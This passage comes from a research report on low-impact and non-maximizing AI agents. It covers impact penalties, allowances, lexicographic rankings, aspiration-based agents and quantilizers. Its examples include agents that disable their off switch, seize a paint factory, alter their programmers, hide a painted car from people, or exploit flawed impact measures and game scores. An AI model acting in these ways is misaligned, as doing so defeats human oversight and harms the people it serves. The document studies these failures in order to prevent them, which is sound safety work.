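Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace states with goals. The designer supplies some auxiliary goals, which the agent isn't asked to pursue. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most that the agent could still earn towards goal i after taking action a in state s, and let ∅ stand for doing nothing. The penalty adds up the changes:

penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

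The agent then maximizes

reward(s, a) − β × penalty(s, a) / scale(s)

where the scale is usually the sum of the values Qᵢ(s, ∅). Here is an invented example with three auxiliary goals:

| Action | Goal 1 | Goal 2 | Goal 3 | Penalty | Penalty / scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 10 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Paint the car in a booth | 9 | 10 | 21 | 2 | 0.05 |
| Spray it in the street | 6 | 5 | 20 | 9 | 0.225 |
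| Take over a paint factory | 14 | 15 | 26 | 15 | 0.375 |

Taking over the factory has the largest penalty, even though it makes every goal easier to reach, because the measure counts gains as well as losses. Turner and colleagues included gains with shutdown in mind. An agent that disables its off switch can achieve more than one that is off, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage it from disabling the switch. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), places the method within work on stopping AI systems from gaining power. Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalizing gains can also hinder changes people want.

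The auxiliary goals don't have to be good ones. Turner and colleagues generated them at random, and five were enough to prevent side effects in their tests. They say this works because goals overlap. Spilled paint interferes with many goals, so an agent that keeps random goals attainable will probably keep the right one attainable too.

They tested the method in five gridworlds, simple worlds made of squares, where an agent could push a crate into a corner, bump into a person, disable its off switch, put a rescued vase back on a belt or block a moving pallet. The full method avoided all five side effects. The original form of relative reachability failed the off-switch and vase tests, and an agent with no penalty failed the crate, person and off-switch tests. These results date from 2018 and 2019. The agents had five actions and at most 20 time steps, and the designers knew in advance which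 side effect to look for.

Later work mostly addresses what the gridworlds left out. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) traces the remaining problems to basic design decisions. *Potential-based multiobjective reinforcement learning approaches to low-impact agents for AI safety* tests impact minimization in agents that learn several objectives at once. By 2026, researchers were applying such penalties to language models.

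### Strange ways to change nothing

Arbital objects that an agent minimizing any cost will search through weird extremes for a slightly lower number. This objection is especially serious when the cost is impact. Huge projects generally take a lot of effort, so minimizing effort discourages them, at least when the measure counts that effort. But a huge project can lower measured impact if it holds the rest of the world in place.

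| What goes wrong | Shown in gridworlds | Argued but not tested |
|---|---|---|
| The agent undoes the benefit of its task | It rescues a vase, then puts it back to be broken | It cures cancer, then kills enough people to keep the death rate unchanged |
| The agent freezes its surroundings | It takes sushi away from a customer, or blocks a pallet | It controls the weather, or alters its programmers so that they act as if it had done nothing |
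| The agent exploits a flaw in the measure | It pushes a box into a corner because every way of moving the box has the same penalty, or disables its off switch because only losses count | It causes a hurricane because its smallest action already disturbs all the air, or relies on a backup AI to make its own impact look small |

The untested examples come from *low impact*. In the hurricane example, weather is chaotic, so if the measure counts displaced air molecules, a butterfly's wingbeat eventually scores about as much as a storm. The measure then gives the agent little reason to avoid causing a storm it wants. In the backup example, which the article credits to Stuart Armstrong, two AIs share a task and each would take over if the other stopped. Each compares acting with doing nothing, finds that the outcome would be almost the same, and concludes that it has hardly any impact. The stepwise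 baseline doesn't help, since the other AI would still take over.

*Mitigating Negative Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (Rustagi and Saisubramanian, 2024) studies a milder version of the backup problem, in which separately trained agents cause side effects only through their joint actions.

The gridworld failures show that a badly chosen baseline or measure of deviation can produce all three kinds of behaviour, even in very simple agents. But the same experiments found combinations of the two that avoided these behaviours, so they don't show that every measure fails. More capable agents can search more plans, so they may find flaws that no gridworld was built to reveal. That seems likely to me, given how readily language models find shortcuts in tests, but nobody has demonstrated it for a carefully designed impact measure.

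A natural fix is to exclude the consequences of the completed task from the impact measure, so the agent has no reason to stop people from noticing a pink car. But *low impact* points out that the agent could then use pink paint made of self-replicating machines, whose spread would also be excluded as a consequence of the task. Telling the two cases apart seems to require knowing which consequences people would mind. A measure that can't do this might still be useful for listing a plan's largest effects, so that a person can approve or reject them.

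### Giving the agent an allowance

A designer can also set a limit on impact and give no credit for staying further below it. Suppose the agent has two plans:

| Plan | Success probability (p) | Measured impact |
|---|---|---|
| Paint the car in a booth | 0.96 | 5 |
| Paint it, then stop anyone from seeing it | 0.95 | 3 |

An agent that requires a success probability of 0.95 and minimizes impact picks the second plan. If it is instead allowed an impact of up to 10, both plans are acceptable and hiding the car gains nothing. If the agent maximizes its success probability within that allowance, it paints the car in the booth, but like any agent with a budget, it would use the rest of the allowance for a tiny increase in p if it could. If it only has to meet both requirements, it has no reason to minimize impact or maximize p, but the plan has to be chosen some other way, such as at random.

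An allowance removes the pressure only when an ordinary plan fits within it. With an allowance of 4, only the plan that hides the car fits. The designer therefore needs to know roughly how much impact an ordinary paint job has.

#### Setting the strength from four numbers

Turner has proposed a way to set the strength of a penalty without knowing all the agent's plans. Let u be a plan's score on the task, between 0 and 1, such as its success probability. The agent picks the plan with the highest value of

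u − impact/R

This is a priced agent with impact as its cost and R as its price for success. The agent does nothing if R is tiny and practically ignores impact if R is huge, so the designer needs a value in between. To find one, the designer estimates the lowest and highest scores of reasonable plans, the most impact a reasonable plan has, and the least impact a catastrophe has.

Suppose reasonable plans score from 0.4 to 0.7 and have an impact of at most 1, while any catastrophe has an impact of at least 10. The best reasonable plan is sure to beat every plan that scores below 0.4 once

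0.7 − 1/R > 0.4, or R > 3.3

A catastrophic plan scores at most 1, so it can't beat even the worst reasonable plan until

1 − 10/R > 0.4 − 1/R, or R > 15

Any R between 3.3 and 15 therefore gives a useful plan that isn't catastrophic. A designer who doesn't know how the agent's units of impact relate to real events can start with an R as small as the impact of making one paper clip and raise it gradually until the agent does something useful. As long as each step multiplies R by less than 4.5, R can't skip the range from 3.3 to 15. Turner and colleagues suggested a similar procedure in 2019, in which the designer weakens the penalty until the agent becomes effective.

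Turner prefers a price to a strict allowance because a price tends to leave more room before a catastrophe. Suppose the costs of plans A to D from the start of this report are impacts, and D is the catastrophe. An agent that maximizes success within an allowance switches to B when the allowance reaches 5 and to D when it reaches a million, which is 200,000 times as high. A priced agent switches to B at a price of 20 and to D at about 101 million, which is about five million times as high.

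All of this assumes that catastrophes have a high measured impact. If a harmful plan exploits a flaw in the measure and scores 0.1, the agent adopts it before any plan that doesn't exploit the flaw. Raising an allowance in tiny steps until some plan reaches the required success probability selects the same plan a minimizer would, the one with the least measured impact. This protects against setting the limit far too high, but it brings back the search for flaws that an allowance was meant to avoid. A designer who trusts the units but not the measure would do better to measure the impact of some ordinary paint jobs and set the allowance a little above it.

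Starting cautiously and loosening slowly is also commercially difficult. In *best reasons for pessimism about impact measures*, Turner notes that this approach adds training time, and that competition encourages developers to cut corners on safety.

#### Adjusting the penalty during use

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, let a program adjust the penalty. They replace the auxiliary goals with scores from several overseers, which can be small language models, and penalize actions whose scores differ from those of a safe default action. The program updates β after each action, much as primal-dual methods update λ. With a step size of 0.1 and a target of 5%, a violation raises β by 0.095 and a safe action lowers it by 0.005. They tested this on a text adventure game with moral choices. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the possible actions, and five copies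 of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 acted as overseers.

| Setting | Violation rate | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always the safest action | 0% | 35.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |

With a target of 15%, the agent committed far fewer violations than with no penalty and earned about the same reward. Stricter targets reduced the reward, although it varied a lot between runs.

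The user no longer has to guess β, but the program starts with no penalty and adds one only after violations, whereas Turner's procedure starts with a very strong penalty. The program also lowers the penalty after every safe action, so it tends to use up the violations that the user allows, much as the flight planner used up its risk bound. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that the method isn't well suited to extremely rare catastrophes.

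A penalty can also make an agent less useful. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studies language-model agents that do favours for one another, sometimes at the expense of a team that isn't present. Penalizing harm to the absent team cut the harm rate among risky favours from 43.9% to 24.1%, but the agents did fewer favours, down from 77.5% to 70.5%. Automatic reports of the errors that earlier favours caused seemed to help agents keep doing favours in safer ways.

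### Putting impact before the task

Another approach ranks the objectives, so that no amount of success at the task can make up for a larger impact. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives an agent five objectives in order of priority: deferring to people, keeping its off switch working, telling the truth, having little impact, and doing its task. The impact measure is a version of attainable utility preservation for agents that can't observe everything.

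The agent maximizes a weighted sum, with the weights far enough apart that the task can't outweigh impact. If the task score lies between −B and B, and c is the smallest impact penalty that has to count, the condition is

weight on impact > (2B/c) × weight on task

If B is 1 and c is 0.01, the weight on impact must be more than 200 times the weight on the task. If arbitrarily small impacts have to count, no finite weight is enough.

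In Nayebi's main theorem, the best policy has an impact penalty of exactly zero and pursues the task only within that limit. This might suit an assistant that answers questions, but painting a car nearly always changes something. If the impact measure counts that change, an agent that strictly puts zero impact before the task would choose not to paint the car.

Strict rankings, which *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) studies with AI safety in mind, lead to the opposite extreme when success comes first, as with the route planners that accepted any cost for a slightly better chance. Reading the costs of plans A to D as impacts again, and adding the option of doing nothing, the rules compare as follows:

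| Rule | Choice |
|---|---|
| Least impact, then highest success | Do nothing |
| Highest success, then least impact | D, with an impact of a million |
| Success within 0.05 of the highest available, then least impact | B |
| Success of at least 0.95, then least impact | B |
| Impact of at most 10, then highest success | B |

The rules that pick B all treat some differences in the first objective as unimportant. *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects* puts the task first but lets the agent fall short of the best possible performance by a set amount, called slack, to reduce side effects. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) distinguishes slack from a threshold. A traveller with slack might accept a journey up to 20% slower than the fastest one, whereas a traveller with a threshold would need to arrive by a fixed time.

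When the task is hard, slack and a fixed requirement permit different plans. If the highest success probability available is 0.60, a plan at 0.55 is acceptable with a slack of 0.05, but no plan meets a requirement of 0.95. Slack also makes the standard depend on plans that the agent will never use. Without plan D, the highest success probability available would be 0.99, and a plan at 0.94 would become acceptable.

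Rustagi (2025), in *Multi-Agent Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, develops planners whose ranking of objectives depends on the context. A painting robot could put the task first in an empty workshop and low impact first beside a school.

Nayebi also proves that small errors in learning the five objectives cause only a small probability of failure, but the result is much weaker for long tasks. Over many rounds, the theorem requires the safety margins to exceed a bound on what the agent could gain later. Impact has the lowest weight of the four safety objectives, so its margin can be large enough only if the agent gives each round less than a ninth of the weight of the round before. The bound on the probability of failure then grows more than ninefold with each added round. In a painting job that takes dozens of steps, the agent would have to learn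 the objectives almost perfectly for this bound to be useful.

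## An agent that chooses at random among acceptable actions

An agent that minimizes its impact tends to pick a plan whose impact is underestimated by the measure it uses, and the same is true of effort or any other cost. In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024) keep the success requirement but don't fully minimize anything. Their agent receives a range of acceptable results and chooses, partly at random, among actions that can still lead to a result in that range.

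The paper comes from SatisfIA, a largely volunteer project led by Jobst Heitzig at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research. In the project's example, users would ask an AI that manages the climate to keep warming between zero and two degrees without lowering global GDP, instead of asking it to maximize some function of temperature and GDP. The project calls such a range an aspiration. It can have an upper end as well as a lower one, and the quantity being measured doesn't have to be something people want more of.

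### Passing the range from step to step

Suppose the agent tracks one quantity, such as the number of apples it brings home. It uses its model of the world to work out the lowest and highest average totals it could achieve from each situation and after each action. It can achieve any average in between by choosing at random between the plans that achieve the lowest and the highest.

That would be a terrible way to plan. *[Aspiration-based designs] 2. Formal framework, basic algorithm*, a post from the same project, warns that an agent asked to restore the pre-industrial temperature might choose at random between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect, with probabilities that make the average come out right. Dima and colleagues instead look for moderate actions, one step at a time:

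1. Pick a candidate action freely, by any rule.
2. Shift the acceptable range by the shortest distance that puts it inside what the candidate can achieve. If the range is too wide to fit, shrink it.
3. If the range had to move up, pick a counteracting action that leads to lower totals. If it had to move down, pick one that leads to higher totals. Fit the range to that action in the same way.
4. Choose between the two at random, giving the free candidate the highest probability that keeps the average within the original range.
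5. Carry out the chosen action, convert its range into one for the new situation, and start again.

In the post's example, a household robot shops for apples. It can walk to the market, take a bus that arrives before closing time on two trips out of three, or stay at home. At the market it buys either three apples or six.

| First action | Lowest average total | Highest average total |
|---|---|---|
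| Walk | 3 | 6 |
| Take the bus | 2 | 4 |
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the household wants an average of 2.2 to 2.8 apples per trip, and the robot's free candidate is to walk. Walking leads to at least 3 apples, so the range moves up by 0.8, to 3–3.6. The counteracting action is to stay at home, which shrinks the range to 0. If the robot walks with probability 7/9 and otherwise stays at home, its average is at most 7/9 × 3.6 = 2.8, the top of the household's range, so 7/9 is the highest probability allowed.

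At the market, the robot's range is 3–3.6. If its free candidate is to buy six apples, the counteracting action is to buy three. It buys six with probability 0.2 and three otherwise, which gives an average of 3.6 at the market and 2.8 overall. If its free candidate is to buy three, it buys three for certain, and the overall average is 2.33.

The bus needs no counteracting action, because 2.2–2.8 already lies between 2 and 4. If the robot takes the bus and reaches the market, its range there rises to 3.45–4.05 to make up for the trips on which it arrives too late.

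Dima and colleagues prove that, whatever rule the agent uses to pick its candidates, the expected total falls within the original range whenever the model is correct and the range was initially feasible. The method also works for several quantities at once, as when a shopper has to buy ten apples or oranges for at most a euro each. The intervals then become higher-dimensional shapes, and the agent may need more than one counteracting action.

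### Required and forbidden events

A required success probability fits this scheme if the agent counts 1 when an event happens and 0 when it doesn't. The expected total is then the event's probability. For the pink car, the user could set a range of 0.95–1 for the car ending up pink and 0–0.01 for a neighbour falling ill. The events can depend on each other, as long as some plan satisfies all the ranges.

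Passing on the range avoids one problem with a total constraint. In the stocking problem, a planner with a perfect forecast saved money by giving up whenever demand was going to be high. This agent can achieve any success probability from 0 to 1 after either forecast, so it keeps the range 0.95–1 in both cases. It spends more on stock because it still tries to meet demand when demand will be high.

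An upper limit on success probability may not stop the agent from choosing an expensive plan for a tiny improvement. Suppose the user sets a range of 0.95–0.98 for this purpose, and the agent's free candidate is plan D, which succeeds with probability 0.9999 at a cost of a million. The algorithm doesn't reject D. If the counteracting action is plan A, with a success probability of 0.80, the agent carries out D about 90% of the time and A the rest, for an average of 0.98. The agent still usually spends a million, and the rest of the time it deliberately takes a plan less likely to succeed.

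A better way to exclude D is to restrict the expected cost to a range too. If it has to stay between 0 and 10, the agent can pick D with a probability of at most 1 in 100,000. The user then has to know roughly what a reasonable plan costs, as they would to set an allowance for impact.

### A soft choice instead of a minimum

Because the agent can pick its free candidate by any rule, designers can choose a rule that makes it safer. Dima and colleagues suggest a criterion called disordering potential, the highest entropy the agent could give to the sequence of future states. It measures how unpredictable the agent could make the future if it tried to, or if it malfunctioned. If the agent could bring about any one of n futures with certainty, its disordering potential is log₂ n bits. A painting robot with four possible futures scores 2 bits, and one that controls a factory and has about 1,000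 scores about 10 bits. Dima and colleagues loosely connect this criterion with preventing power-seeking.

Another criterion is how far an action deviates from a default policy, which designers might obtain by observing how people do similar tasks. An action scores higher the less often the default policy would choose it.

Dima and colleagues advise against adding up the criteria and picking the action with the lowest sum, because this would bring back the risks of optimization. Minimizing even a sensible criterion can have silly results. Suppose a robot has a week to pick fourteen apples, can pick at most six a day, and tries to keep each day's work as light as possible. It does nothing for four days, picks two apples on the fifth, and then has to pick six on each of the last two.

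They recommend a soft random choice instead, in which the agent picks action a with a probability proportional to

exp(−β × (α₁g₁(a) + α₂g₂(a) + …))

Each g is a criterion to keep low, each α is its weight, and β controls how strongly the criteria affect the choice. Its inverse, 1/β, is called the temperature. When β is zero, all actions are equally likely, and as β grows, the agent comes closer to always choosing the minimum.

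Suppose three plans for painting the car all meet the success requirement. Two are from the discussion of impact, painting it in a booth (impact 5) and painting it and then hiding it (impact 3). The third is spraying it in the street (impact 9).

| β | Paint and hide (3) | Paint in a booth (5) | Spray in the street (9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 0.1 | 42% | 35% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 71% | 26% | 4% |
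| 1 | 88% | 12% | 0.2% |
| 5 | 99.995% | 0.005% | practically 0% |

A minimizer always hides the car, while the soft agent with β at 0.5 hides it 71% of the time. Lowering β to 0.1 reduces this to 42%, but the agent then sprays in the street on almost a quarter of its jobs. Soft choice weakens the criterion's influence everywhere, including where the criterion is right, and no value of β makes the booth the most likely choice. Soft choice works best when the criterion is roughly accurate, few actions exploit its flaws, and those actions score only slightly better on it.

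### What random choice costs

Choosing at random can cost far more than necessary. If the acceptable range for the probability of success is 0.95–1 and the agent picks its free candidate from plans A to D with equal probability, it carries out D at least a quarter of the time, so its average cost is over 250,000. The lowest-cost plan that meets the requirement costs 5.

A random action can also do harm. Dima and colleagues reply that an adequate action chosen at random is "very unlikely to be special in a harmful way". This is plausible for an easy task such as buying apples, which has many harmless solutions, but less so for a very demanding task, where most successful plans might involve taking control of things. The risk also accumulates over many steps, as it did for the agent that could come across an escape at every decision.

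The probabilities also depend on how the designer lists the actions. With β at 0.5, the agent sprays in the street 4% of the time. If the designer lists street spraying as ten separate actions, one for each nozzle setting, the total rises to 27%, although nothing about the world has changed. Dima and colleagues show that changing the units of the measured quantities, say from euros to dollars, doesn't affect most of the method, but their result doesn't cover changes in how the actions are listed.

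Another weakness of the guarantee is that it covers only the average. In the worked example, the robot walks to the market with probability 7/9 and buys six apples on a fifth of those trips. It therefore comes home with no apples 22% of the time, three 62% of the time, and six 16% of the time, but never with a number in the range 2.2–2.8.

According to the project's post, the differences average out because the household shops every week and keeps a small stock. Averaging doesn't help with an ice age or any other task that happens only once, so there the user needs something stronger. Dima and colleagues give a formula for the variance of the total, so the agent can prefer actions that keep the variance low. The user can also make a bad outcome a forbidden event, for example by requiring the probability of coming home with nothing to be at most 0.05, but this only limits outcomes that someone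 has thought of in advance.

The spread also depends on how the range moves from step to step. The post considers a robot that can buy one apple or none on each of two days and aims for a total of one on average. If the robot rescales its target to the middle of what each action allows, it tosses a coin on both days and ends up with none or two half the time, although it could have bought exactly one. Shifting the range as little as possible avoids this.

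### Sampling from a trusted distribution

Basing the choice on a default policy solves the problem of how to list actions. If the weight on deviation from the default is 1/β, each candidate's probability is proportional to its probability under the default, adjusted for the other criteria. Splitting street spraying into ten actions then divides its default probability among them without changing the total. Developers of language models already use a formula of this kind. According to *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026), the ideal solution for the final stages of training is usually the original model's probabilities multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with reward.

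Jessica Taylor's quantilizers depend more directly on a trusted distribution over actions, which might weight each action by how likely a person is to take it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement *New paper* (2015) explains that a quantilizer ranks actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the top part of the distribution. A 0.1-quantilizer, for example, samples from the top 10%.

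The guarantee takes one line to derive. A quantilizer that samples from the top fraction q makes each action at most 1/q times as likely as it was in the trusted distribution. If c(a) is any harm that an action does, whether or not anybody has measured it, then

expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm of the trusted distribution

Instead of minimizing cost, a quantilizer could discard plans below the required success probability and sample from the lowest-cost part of the rest. The minimizer always picked plan E, the harmful street spraying. If people would choose E for one job in 10,000, an agent that samples from the lowest-cost tenth of a trusted distribution of human choices picks it for at most one job in 1,000. The same bound limits how often the agent builds a maximizer to do the work, which people rarely do when they paint a car.

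This protection weakens as the task gets harder. If half of the trusted plans meet the requirement, the agent can choose at random among that half, which at most doubles the expected harm. If only one in a million does, the agent has to make some plans at least a million times as likely as before, and the limit on expected harm becomes practically worthless.

| Design | What it guarantees | What it leaves open |
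|---|---|---|
| Least cost with required success | Success probability of at least p\*, at the lowest counted cost | Harm that the cost leaves out |
| Aspiration-based agent | Expected totals and event probabilities within the given ranges | Anything without a range, and the result of a single run |
| Quantilizer | Expected harm of any kind at most 1/q times that of the trusted distribution | Success, unless the agent first discards plans below p\* |

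The first two guarantees depend on an accurate model of the world, and the third depends on a distribution that is actually safe. According to *Explained simply quantilizers*, Taylor's main theorem is roughly that you can't do better than a quantilizer if all you know about the true cost is that the trusted policy keeps its average within some limit.

MIRI acknowledges that quantilizers do poorly when they make repeated decisions. If a 0.1-quantilizer makes ten decisions separately, it can make a particular sequence of actions ten billion times as likely as it would be under the trusted distribution. Sampling a whole plan at once limits the increase to a factor of ten, but long plans are hard to sample and compare. The aspiration-based agent doesn't have this problem with the quantities it tracks, because its guarantee covers the whole task.

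A simple approximation is to sample N actions and take the best, which makes each action at most N times as likely as before. Training an agent to behave this way is harder, and Forethought, a research organization, has called it an open problem in a discussion of risk-averse AI.

Sampling from a smaller top fraction can also make results worse. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) explains that when a score has a long tail of large errors relative to the true goal, selecting for higher scores eventually lowers the true result. Suppose one plan in 100 is worthless but mistakenly gets a top score. Such plans make up 10% of the top tenth and all of the top hundredth. *How to post-train on a surrogate* studies a remedy, using a limited number of accurate ratings to correct the score before optimizing it.

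### Experiments and later work

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed scores. In a pinball game, a maximizer learned to trap the ball between two bumpers, where it could bounce indefinitely. By the true measure, quantilizers that learned from human play did better than the maximizers on all three tasks. They clearly beat plain imitation of the human players only on a hopping robot task, and only when they learned from the top 1% of attempts. They did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks. These small tests support caution about maximizing more than they support quantilizers in particular.

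There is less evidence for aspiration-based agents. Dima and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations for each number of measured quantities from one to eight, to measure how quickly their algorithm finds the plans it needs to set up its ranges. The average number of attempts was small and grew roughly in proportion to the number of quantities. In a sample run on a five-by-five grid, the agent's final target stayed within its original range. Early experiments also suggested that an agent with one measured quantity could learn by trial and error. These experiments test whether the method works and how much computation it takes, but not whether a soft choice over safety criteria prevents side effects, which is the main reason to want one.

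Heitzig has since kept the soft choice but changed the goal. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) propose an agent that tries to increase people's power, roughly the number of different goals they could reach. The agent doesn't guess which goals people actually have. It measures a person's power by squaring the probability that they could reach each possible goal, adding the squares, and taking the logarithm to base 2. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has log₂(1 + 1) = 1 bit of power. Someone who can only choose between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes at 50% each, has log₂(4 × 0.25) = 0 bits. The same increase in power counts for more when it goes to people who have little.

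The agent scores each action by how bad it is for long-term human power, then picks actions with probability proportional to score^(−β). Halving an action's score makes it 2^β times as likely, or twice as likely if β is 1 and 1,024 times as likely if β is 10. Heitzig and Potham keep β finite to avoid the risks of over-optimization. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), they derive much of the power measure from explicit principles and leave its practical tests to a companion paper.

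This later agent always prefers more human power to less, so it no longer has an upper limit on what it pursues. If the power measure has a flaw, only β limits how strongly the agent favours actions that exploit the flaw.
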